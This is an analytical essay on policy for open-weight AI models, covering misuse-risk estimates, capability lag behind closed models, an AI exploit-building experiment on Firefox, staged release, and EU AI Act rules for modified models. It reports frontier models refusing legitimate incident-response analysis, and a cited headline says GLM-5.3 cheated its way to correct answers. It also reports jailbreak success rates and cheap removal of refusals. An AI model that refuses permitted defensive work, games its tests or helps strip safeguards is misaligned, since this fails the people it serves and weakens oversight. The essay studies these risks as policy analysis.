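The argument for a stricter limit on published weights is mostly that the same testing mistake can do more damage. Suppose tests miss a dangerous ability in one model out of twenty, and criminals who exploit such a model do €1 million of damage a month. If a host notices and blocks them after two months, the damage is €2 million. A publisher can't block them, and if they use their copies for three years, the damage is €36 million. The expected damage per release is therefore €100,000 for the host and €1.8 million for the publisher, although both tested equally well.

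To bring the publisher's risk down to the host's, a regulator would have to require tests that miss dangers one-eighteenth as often, or refuse publication at a lower capability level. Nobody knows how to improve the tests that much, so the lower limit is the practical option. The figures are invented, and the ratio depends on how quickly the host notices the danger and how long the model stays useful to criminals. But publishing carries more risk than hosting whatever the figures, as long as the host notices and acts.

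*The problem with DeepSeek*, from the newsletter Transformer, recalls that people discovered only after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that the image generator could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down but still circulates widely. The newsletter criticised DeepSeek for publishing its v3.2 model without any sign of safety tests in the accompanying documentation. It considered v3.2 probably too weak to be dangerous, but argued that some later model will be dangerous and that a developer has to find out which one before publishing it.

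Tse and colleagues also set a lower capability limit for open weights than for closed models, because a closed model's safeguards and access controls reduce some of the risk. They add that the size of the difference should depend on how effectively the company governs itself. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, so some hosts deserve much less credit for their safeguards than others. A regulator should give a host a higher limit only for controls that the host has shown to work.

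Supporters of open weights also reply that defenders need them. Their best example is Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 break-in. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with leading models through commercial interfaces, but those models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence away from any outside company. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firm Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for near-frontier security work.

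However, Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself, not necessarily one that everyone can download. Commey describes two ways to give defenders what they need without publishing weights. An organisation could keep a vetted model on its own servers for emergencies, or a host could switch on a more permissive mode for responders whose identity it has checked. Either might have worked for Hugging Face, a large company with a security team. They would work less well for volunteers who maintain small pieces of widely used software, because somebody has to decide who qualifies. If hosts don't offer such arrangements, a strict limit on published weights leaves many defenders without a model that will help them.

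### Lighter duties

The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It says they should weigh how bad the harm would be and how confident they are in that estimate. It also points out that model developers aren't the only ones who can prevent harm, since banks can block fraudulent payments and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their orders.

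The article also argues that seemingly neutral rules favour companies that keep their models closed. A developer that controls who uses its model can handle licensing, export controls or liability for misuse fairly easily, but a publisher lacks that control and faces open-ended legal risk. If publishers respond by keeping their best models closed, everyone else will have to rent capable AI from a few large firms, and developers will have fewer published models to build on. The article reports that by August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 models derived from Mistral's, 140,000 from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen.

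Two American writers add that restrictions in the United States would leave open-weight models to Chinese developers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. It also cites a 2025 government test in which common jailbreaks got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Hedlin likewise fears that if the United States withdraws, less safe Chinese models will spread everywhere.

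The market figures don't show that testing duties cause this problem. Chinese models gained their lead while American publishers faced no federal duty to test open weights, and the Manhattan Institute itself attributes their success mainly to price and irregular American releases. If tests are expensive, a government can pay for them. Hedlin proposes that Washington promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set performance and safety standards, which would reward developers for testing rather than exempt them from it.

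Even the proposals for lighter treatment leave room for testing before release. The Manhattan Institute suggests letting American companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The AI Frontiers article says governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluation before release, with the results sent to public bodies and a written justification of the decision. It would loosen the limit on publication and put the burden of proof on the government, but it says there are few good objections to the tests.

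### Choosing the comparison

Those who want lighter duties usually rely on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. If an open model only offers abilities that people can already get cheaply and easily, blocking its release would lose the benefits and prevent little harm. This argument is sensible, but its conclusion depends on which models are used for comparison.

Moonshot adopted a version of the idea for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It removed hacking-related data from the model's training and reported that the model scored 81.0% on its internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions. Nobody had independently verified the results. K3.1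 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, whose weights were already public.

If "absolute frontier" includes closed models, as it appears to, Moonshot's rule would let it publish any model up to the level of the best hosted one. But many attackers can't make full use of that hosted model, so published weights and poorly guarded services are a better baseline for judging misuse risk.

This stricter baseline also has a weakness, because it rises with every release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, and CAISI found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 followed in August and, by Z.ai's own figures, more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks. Each developer could describe its model as one more step beyond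 the last, yet the change over the summer was large. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

The comparison model may also have been too dangerous to publish. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, so a new model of similar ability would seem to add little risk by comparison. Transformer describes the resulting attitude that if dangerous models are going to exist anyway, developers may as well release another. A regulator can avoid this by allowing comparisons only with models that have passed a proper assessment, as the EU's Code largely does for its lighter treatment of "similarly safe" models. It could also fix the baseline at a certain date and update it only after a review.

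### How far open models trail closed ones

The most common measure of marginal risk is how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The fullest public study of this lag for hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026 it compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 short tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

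AISI also tested the models on attacking simulated computer networks. The main attack takes 32 successive steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse than another closed model that was seven months older. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

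Other estimates differ by a few months:

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
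| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI gives matching models instead of a lag, so its rows come from comparing release dates. These figures don't clearly show that open models are catching up. AISI thinks they are, since it had measured a hacking lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, but it hasn't published those earlier results model by model. Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag grew slightly. Its estimate for GLM-5.3 is also no shorter than AISI's for GLM-5.2, even though GLM-5.3 is the stronger model. This may be partly because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. AISI had warned that its result couldn't predict whether open models would repeat them.

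The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 at about the level closed models had reached early in 2026, before Mythos Preview. But in Anthropic's tests on Chrome's code engine, GLM-5.3 produced nearly as many working exploits as Mythos Preview. A regulator who relied on an average could miss the skill that matters most to an attacker.

People can draw opposite conclusions from the lag between closed and published models. A publisher can argue that its model adds little risk because closed models could already do the same things four months ago. AISI instead treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before others can exploit them using models without safeguards. On that view, a short lag makes publication more worrying. AISI's reading is more persuasive for hacking, because an ability that only a host's vetted customers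 can use isn't yet available to criminals.

Cheaper models can increase misuse even when they add no new ability, but they also make it cheaper for defenders to check their own software. At advertised rates, a long attempt on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. About 70 attempts with V4-Pro would cost an attacker as much as one with Opus, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. AISI probably underestimated the open models' abilities a little, because it didn't try hard to draw them out.

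### The Firefox experiment

Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3 gives more direct evidence of what a published model can add. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code is usually public before users get the update, and an attacker can study it in the meantime to work out what the flaw was. This used to take considerable expertise or special access to a leading closed model.

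*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises tests in which GLM-5.3 did this work on its own. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest success took 12 hours. None of the companies hosting the model, including Z.ai, refused or blocked the work, though the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

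The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, and a real attacker might have to repeat some of that. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after the team had spent about as much. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which the team reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

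Even with these limits, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the AI Frontiers article's August 2025 claim that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. That claim may still be roughly right for some other dangers, but it is out of date for hacking. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks in Irregular's tests, which also suggests the claim is out of date.

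The experiment doesn't by itself show that Z.ai should have kept the weights private. Ament and colleagues recommend that software companies keep fixes private until they can deliver them, and that they deliver them faster. Firefox and Chrome already send updates every week. If that interval shrank to a few hours, this danger would mostly disappear, whoever had the model. But a new defence takes time to spread, and many software projects have far fewer staff than Mozilla.

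### A model of who is delayed

In a 2026 paper, Commey raises the possibility that withholding a model could delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. A government agency or rich criminal group that can't download a model may steal it, train another on its answers, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign equivalent. A small organisation trying to protect itself often can't do any of these.

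The paper assumes that members of each group find an adequate substitute at a constant average rate. If that rate is λ per year, the chance that someone still has no substitute after t years is:

e^(−λt)

In the paper's main example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits for a substitute are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, an attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, and a defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the model helps only those who don't already have a substitute, so publishing it after a year would help defenders more, provided the model is equally useful to both groups.

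Different rates can reverse the result. If λ is 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the chances are 82% and 22%, and publication helps attackers far more. Much of the case for withholding weights depends on a third group, which Commey calls opportunistic attackers. They lack the money and skill to find a substitute, so publication gives them almost the whole benefit of the model.

Commey scores four policies by adding up each one's benefits over time and subtracting the harm, with later years counting for less. He also subtracts a one-off amount for losses that result from being unable to recall the weights. He then repeats the calculation for 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Higher scores are better, and the scores have no natural unit.

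| Policy | Score in the main example | Share of combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, publication later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges to illustrate how the arguments work, not from data, so the shares aren't probabilities. With narrower ranges, controlled access does best in 7.7% of combinations. With wider ranges, it does best in 32.3%, almost as often as publication with safeguards. It also does much better when the assumed harm from opportunistic attackers is high. The best head start for defenders in the main example is 1.72 years, but this is close to the paper's two-year maximum, and Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation.

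The main example assumes that safeguards on published weights prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though skilled attackers can remove them. That figure may be too high, because a skilled group can also publish its modified version for others to use, and thousands of models with their safeguards disabled are already online. With the other figures unchanged, the paper's equations imply that publication with safeguards scores worse than controlled access if the safeguards prevent less than about 42% of this misuse. If they prevented none, controlled access would have the best score of the four.

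The paper also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. In 2026 the most likely substitute was often another company's open-weight model, which both groups could download on the same day. The argument depends on a difference between the two groups' delays, and that would shrink it. Some defenders would still struggle to run such a model. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which is beyond most small organisations.

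The release lags in the previous table can't fill in the missing rates either, because they measure when a comparable model came out, not when a particular group could use it. Commey's model is therefore weak evidence for any of the four policies. It is mainly useful for identifying which assumptions decide the result. In the model, the harm from opportunistic attackers matters at least as much as whether sophisticated attackers or defenders find a substitute first.

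### Staged release and GLM-5.3

Staged release looks like a reasonable compromise, because defenders get a head start and the public still gets the weights. Z.ai used it for GLM-5.3. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the model launched on the company's own services on 14 August 2026. Z.ai said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after more safety evaluation and hardening against misuse.

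The company had good reason to be careful. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it had trained the model to find security flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the designers intended. Its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in one version. Offering a model through an interface first is useful when such surprises occur, because the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

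The early stage also helped defenders. Z.ai said it had worked with security teams in China to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that 1,097 of them were of medium or high severity and that some were about 40 years old. But only 53 had become public by the launch, and thousands remained secret while Z.ai notified the projects concerned. A project can fix a flaw without announcing it, so these numbers don't show how many were still open when the weights came out. Still, hundreds of projects, many run by volunteers, are unlikely to have tested and distributed their fixes within two weeks.

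Commey's paper has a formula for the chance that a head start works, meaning that a selected defender puts protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's main example sets μ at 2.5, so defenders take nearly five months on average, and λ at 0.95. At these rates, a two-week head start works about 9% of the time, a five-month one 55%, and a one-year one 70%. The rates are illustrative, and some defenders can act within days. But if protection usually takes months, a two-week head start mostly gives the developer time for tests.

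The stage seems to have achieved little as a safety check. Anthropic's researchers later got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time with simple techniques, so the hardening either didn't happen or didn't last. Z.ai had also announced its timetable before finishing the evaluations. Promising customers a date makes a release harder to stop, though it doesn't prove that Z.ai would have ignored a bad result.

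Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos Preview. It gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing and never published the weights. Fasano and colleagues say that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, and that the programme gave them a head start before attackers had similar models. The head start lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3 made comparable abilities available to everyone. One company's release can therefore undo another's caution, which is a reason to apply the same rule to all companies. Anthropic also chose the participants, so defenders it left out got no head start.

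A staged release is more likely to work if the next step depends on results instead of a date. Commey suggests milestones such as tested corrections, protected systems and help for organisations that couldn't otherwise act in time. The developer, or preferably somebody without a commercial interest, would also need the power to cancel publication. Under these conditions, a staged release is a good option for a model near the limit. For a model far below the limit, the delay inconveniences legitimate users and protects almost nobody. For a model far above it, delay makes publication acceptable only if defences improve in the meantime.

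### Facts and values

Better data could settle some of these disagreements without anyone having to agree on whether openness is good. Hosts could report how often they refuse legitimate security work and how long a wrongly refused defender waits for access. Researchers could measure how many people use models modified not to refuse, and how many of them would have given up if they had needed to remove the refusals themselves. Software projects could record how long it takes after a flaw is reported for users to install the fix. Commey lists similar gaps in the data, including the number of attackers who can act only because weights are public.

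Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. Transformer argues that developers should show a model is safe enough before taking an irreversible step, while the AI Frontiers article argues that governments should show a model is dangerous before restricting it. When the evidence is poor, these positions lead to opposite decisions about the same model. The choice between them depends on whether it seems worse to lose years of useful research and competition or to release a dangerous model that can't be recalled.

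People also disagree about how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against large everyday benefits. Commey's calculation takes the social cost of a catastrophe as given. Someone also has to decide how much avoiding dependence on a handful of companies is worth. Hedlin and the Manhattan Institute count American leadership as a benefit in itself, but a regulator in Brussels or a hospital in Nairobi has no particular reason to do so.

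Disagreements about the acceptable limit involve both facts and values. Tests can estimate how much harm a published model might do, but they can't determine how much harm a society should accept in return for the benefits. Evidence can still change people's minds without changing their values. Someone who would restrict open weights only on confident evidence of danger had much more reason to restrict a model with strong hacking abilities after the Firefox experiment in October 2026 than in August 2025.

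## When does EU law treat a modified open model as a new one?

The argument over equal duties is mostly about the developer who trains a model and first publishes it. Once the weights are out, anyone can retrain them, combine them with others or compress them, and publish the result, known as a derivative. Under EU law, whoever makes a derivative becomes its provider only if they changed the original significantly. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a change as significant if it used more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and hardly anyone uses that much.

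### The one-third rule

No article of the AI Act explains when a modified general-purpose model becomes a new one or who then becomes its provider, though Recital 97 mentions that people may modify or fine-tune such models "into new models". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces some of the confusion to the lack of a clear definition of an AI model, which leaves it uncertain whether anyone is responsible for some modified models.

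Section 3.2 of the European Commission's 2025 guidelines covers downstream modifiers, meaning those who change a model but are neither its original provider nor working for that provider. They become providers only if their change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The idea comes from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul that alters its performance, purpose or type.

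Because significance is hard to measure, the Commission gives an indicative criterion. A modifier probably counts as a provider if:

computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original

If a modifier can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, for instance because the developer kept it secret, the modifier should instead use a third of the compute threshold for the original's category. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

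The Commission chose a relative line so that it would treat small and large models alike. If a modifier retrains all of a dense model's parameters, the parameter count cancels out of the comparison:

(6 × P × new tokens) ÷ (6 × P × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

A modifier therefore exceeds the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The formula puts Llama 3 405B's training at about 16 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to use more than 5 trillion. The threshold is a sensible way to tell whether someone has taught a model a lot of new material, but it measures added danger poorly because people can undo trained refusals with very little data.

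### Duties above the line

A modifier who crosses the line takes on very different duties depending on the original model.

| Duty | Original without systemic risk | Original with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Covers only the modification; free and open-source releases are exempt | Covers the modification, with no open-source exemption |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Cover only the data used for the modification | The same |
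| EU representative, if the modifier is based elsewhere | Needed, with the same open-source exemption | Needed |
| Notice to the Commission | None | Within two weeks, with an estimate of the computation |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | None | All needed |

In the right-hand column, the European Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities, like the original, so the modifier must meet the full systemic-risk duties. The Commission's general FAQ describes modifiers' duties as limited to documenting their changes and the new data they used. That is roughly right for ordinary models but misleading for anyone who heavily retrains a systemic-risk model.

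In the left-hand column, even a very large modification usually leads to paperwork but no safety tests. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with roughly 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that used half that amount to modify the model would become a provider, but the total would be about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still well below the systemic-risk threshold.

A developer who modifies an ordinary model can probably also turn it into a systemic-risk one. Adding 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ exceeds the one-third threshold and takes the total past 10²⁵. Section 3.2 doesn't cover this case, but under the guidelines' annex, developers who start from existing weights should include the computation used to produce those weights in their own total.

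### Three cases

In the first case, the original developer used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. At the earlier assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip, a modifier could spend about $11 million before reaching it.

That allowance applies only if the original developer disclosed enough to estimate the model's training compute. Otherwise, the modifier must use the fallback of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is three times stricter. A company that added 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be the provider of a systemic-risk model under the fallback, but would have no provider duties if the original compute could be estimated, even though it did the same work on the same weights. This gives modifiers a reason to prefer models whose developers publish their training figures.

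In the second case, someone fine-tunes a systemic-risk model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Training the model on 100 million tokens would use roughly 0.001% of the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would take about 24 hours of H100 time at 50% utilisation and cost less than $50. Reaching the threshold would take about 7.9 trillion tokens, or 79,000 times as much text.

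A hundred million tokens is still far more than most people need to remove a model's refusals. Even the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, whose million-dollar budget could buy about a quarter of the original training computation, would probably stay below the threshold for a new model.

Under the wording of the Commission's main test, removing a model's refusals could make someone a provider even if it takes less than a third of the original computation, because that figure is only indicative and the change may greatly affect the risk. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that would class jailbreaking as a substantial modification. But the European Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original computation, and a modifier could reasonably rely on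 that. A modifier could also reasonably argue that removing refusals from a systemic-risk model adds no new risk in law, since the original provider should already have assessed the model without them.

In the third case, four companies retrain a model one after another, each using 20% as much computation as the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each company uses 6 × 10²⁴ and stays below the 10²⁵ line. Together they use 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is 2.4 times the amount that would have made a single company a provider.

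The result is the same whether each company compares its work with the first model or with the version it received. If it uses the version it received, the shares fall from 20% to about 17%, 14% and 12.5%, because each version has more computation behind it than the last. The guidelines contain no rule for adding up the work of successive modifiers. If the four were following a common plan, the Commission might treat them as one developer, since it usually regards the coordinator of a consortium as the provider, but unrelated companies that each download and modify the previous one's model have no coordinator.

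### The original provider and the stranger

Under the lifecycle rule in paragraph 23 of the European Commission's guidelines, the original provider's later changes never create a new model, however large they are, and neither do changes that someone else makes on the provider's behalf. The one-third threshold applies only to downstream actors, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025).

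If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later adds another 2 × 10²⁴, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the developer must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. If a stranger downloads the original weights and does the same extra training, the stranger has added only 22% of the original computation, which is too little to become a provider. Nobody is then responsible for testing the stranger's model, even though its weights could be identical to the developer's.

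An earlier draft of the guidelines would have avoided this result. In April 2025, the AI Office proposed adding the original developer's computation to the modifier's, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). If the total passed 10²⁵, the AI Office would have presumed that the modifier was the provider of a systemic-risk model. This rule would have covered the stranger here, and also the last in a chain of modifiers who together took an ordinary model over the threshold. It doesn't appear in section 3.2 of the final text.

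The draft also used fixed thresholds instead of relative ones. For a systemic-risk original, the threshold was about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to today's fallback. The final rule therefore allows about four times as much compute for modifying Llama 3 405B before the result counts as a new model, and the difference is greater for larger models.

It is reasonable to ask more of the original provider, because it has the training data, the earlier test results and staff who know the model. An outside developer may have none of these. The lifecycle rule also stops the provider from escaping its duties by renaming a lightly changed model. But the danger from a set of weights doesn't depend on who last trained them. The draft shows that the Commission could have counted an outside developer's work differently and still used thresholds.

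Fine-tuning a model through its provider's interface may count as a modification by the provider. The European Commission says in a footnote that whether the original provider or a downstream actor has modified a model depends on the case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. The provider keeps that control when a customer fine-tunes a model through the interface, so the Commission could treat the result as part of the provider's own model, which the provider would then have to keep assessing. The same fine-tuning done on downloaded weights counts as a modification by a downstream actor.

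### Distillation, merging and compression

A rule based on computation works reasonably well for fine-tuning, because more training usually changes a model more. It works badly for other ways of making a derivative, partly because the European Commission defines "training compute" in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. For models that carry systemic risk, and when deciding whether a model does, it uses a cumulative total that also includes work such as generating private training data.

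The difference can be large in reinforcement learning, where much of the computation may go into producing attempts for the system to score. On a strict reading, someone who modifies an ordinary model could leave that computation out of the count.

Distillation can produce a derivative that contains none of the original model's weights. A developer who starts with random weights and trains them on a larger model's answers hasn't modified the larger model, so the usual rules for a new model apply. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. At that level it would probably count as a general-purpose model, but it would reach only about 7% of the systemic-risk threshold.

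More often, a developer will take an existing small model and fine-tune it on the larger one's answers. The one-third rule then presumably compares the fine-tuning with the small model's original training, since those are the weights that the developer changed. Suppose the larger model has 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3, and writes a billion tokens of answers for the 8-billion-parameter model to learn from:

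- writing the answers: 2 × 104 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- training on them: 6 × 8 billion × 1 billion = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Generating the answers uses most of the compute, and the narrow definition leaves that step out. Even with both generation and training counted, the total is about 0.1% of the amount that would make the developer a provider. The cumulative definition leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data, so a developer could lower its total by training on answers that somebody had already published.

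The rules are less clear when a provider distils its own model. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, reads paragraph 23 as generally treating the distilled version as part of the same model. A small version of a systemic-risk model would then keep its parent's status. That reading is hard to reconcile with the annex, which excludes the parent's training from the total. The exclusion suggests that the small version may need to be classified separately.

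**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. This takes almost no computation, so it would never cross the one-third line. Under the annex, however, a merged model's cumulative total must include the computation used to train all the models that went into it. If a third party merges two unrelated models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

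The European Commission could resolve this by counting the second model's training as part of the modification. The modifier would then have added as much computation as the original model's training used, and would clearly be a provider. But people often merge fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and counting the base model's training twice would make a trivial change count as a large one. The guidelines don't explain how to treat shared training.

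**Compression** reduces the computing resources needed to run a model. The most common method, quantisation, stores each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 70 billion parameters from 140 gigabytes to 35. Simple quantisation involves no further training, so it adds no compute to count towards the one-third threshold. If a developer retrains a model to work at lower precision, the Commission counts every training operation in full, even when the arithmetic is less precise.

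A compressed model is rarely more capable than the original, so it is reasonable not to treat it as new. But compression can make a model usable by people who couldn't afford the hardware for the full version. The Commission's main test mentions systemic risk, which the Act defines partly by a model's reach, so in an extreme case compression might count as a significant change. Nothing in section 3.2 suggests that the Commission intends to use the test that way.

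### How many derivatives exist

The AI Frontiers figures for August 2025 add up to more than 338,000 derivatives of Mistral's, Meta's and Alibaba's models alone. By contrast, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, and another 126 that might exceed it.

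More recent figures show where derivatives come from but not how many there are. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 69% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Meta's share fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. Chinese models together accounted for 70% and European ones for 4%.

These shares come from a selective count. Lambert and Brand identified derivatives by the tag uploaders use to name the base model, and included only those with more than five downloads that were based on about 1,500 leading models. They left out versions repackaged for people to run on their own computers, many of which are compressed. Nobody can count the derivatives that people keep private.

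When the European Commission published the guidelines, it expected few modifications to meet its criterion and called the rule "primarily forward-looking". Nearly all of these derivatives therefore have no provider of their own. In many cases the original model isn't in the systemic-risk class either. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and a dense model of that size would need more than 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Most small models are also less dangerous, so this problem is smaller than it looks from the numbers alone.

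### When nobody becomes a new provider

If the original model carries systemic risk, its provider remains responsible for assessing what others might do with it. The European Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should cover them in its own assessment. Measure 5.1 of the Code supports this reading, since it calls for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks.

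This is hard to do in an assessment made before release. The four companies in the third case together nearly doubled the computation used to train the model, but no single company's modification was large enough to shift responsibility away from the original provider. That provider's duty continues after publication, so it should reassess the risk when it learns of a worrying derivative, though by then it can't change the copies others already have.

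The Act's rules for AI systems apply separately, however much computation a modifier used. A system is a model plus the other components people need to use it, such as an interface. If a start-up lightly fine-tunes an open model and sells it as a tool for ranking job applicants, the start-up has no model duties, but it does have duties as the provider of a high-risk system, which begin in December 2027. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) adds that companies offering chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with AI. These rules cover how a particular product treats people and don't require the start-up to find out whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

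The new ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images is closer to a safety duty for derivatives. According to Mayer Brown, from 2 December 2026 companies may not market a system that is made to produce such material or lacks reasonable measures to prevent it, and deployers may not use a system to produce it. The ban therefore covers a modifier who sells an altered image generator as an app, even if the alteration took only an hour. Someone who uploads only the altered weights can argue that the ban does not apply because they have supplied a model, not a system.

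The commercial-activity condition also applies to those who modify models, so a hobbyist who uploads altered weights for free may fall outside the Act even after exceeding the one-third threshold. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so criminal law and liability rules may still apply to the uploader.

If an anonymous hobbyist removes the refusals from an open model that isn't in the systemic-risk class and posts the weights for free, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to check what the altered model can do before other people download it. In this example, the hobbyist used too little computation to become a provider, wasn't doing business and didn't supply a system, and the original developer never had to test for severe risks.

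## Where should derivatives below the EU threshold sit?

The EU's one-third rule measures how much computation was used to change a model, which is a poor guide to what the change did. A determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Someone else could spend a thousand times as much teaching the same model Latvian without making it more dangerous. Lowering the threshold enough to cover the stripped model would therefore also cover many harmless derivatives.

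Regulators could rely on the original provider to test for changes it can foresee, or let derivatives inherit the original's legal status. They could act on measured changes in a model's abilities or safeguards, put duties on hosting platforms and commercial deployers, or let the Commission designate individual derivatives. Three invented derivatives help to compare these arrangements:

- A Latvian hospital trains an open-weight systemic-risk model on 100 million tokens of local medical text and shares the result with other hospitals. The computing costs less than $50. The training slightly weakens the model's refusals, and nobody notices.
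- A hobbyist removes the refusals from the same model and posts it for free under a pseudonym.
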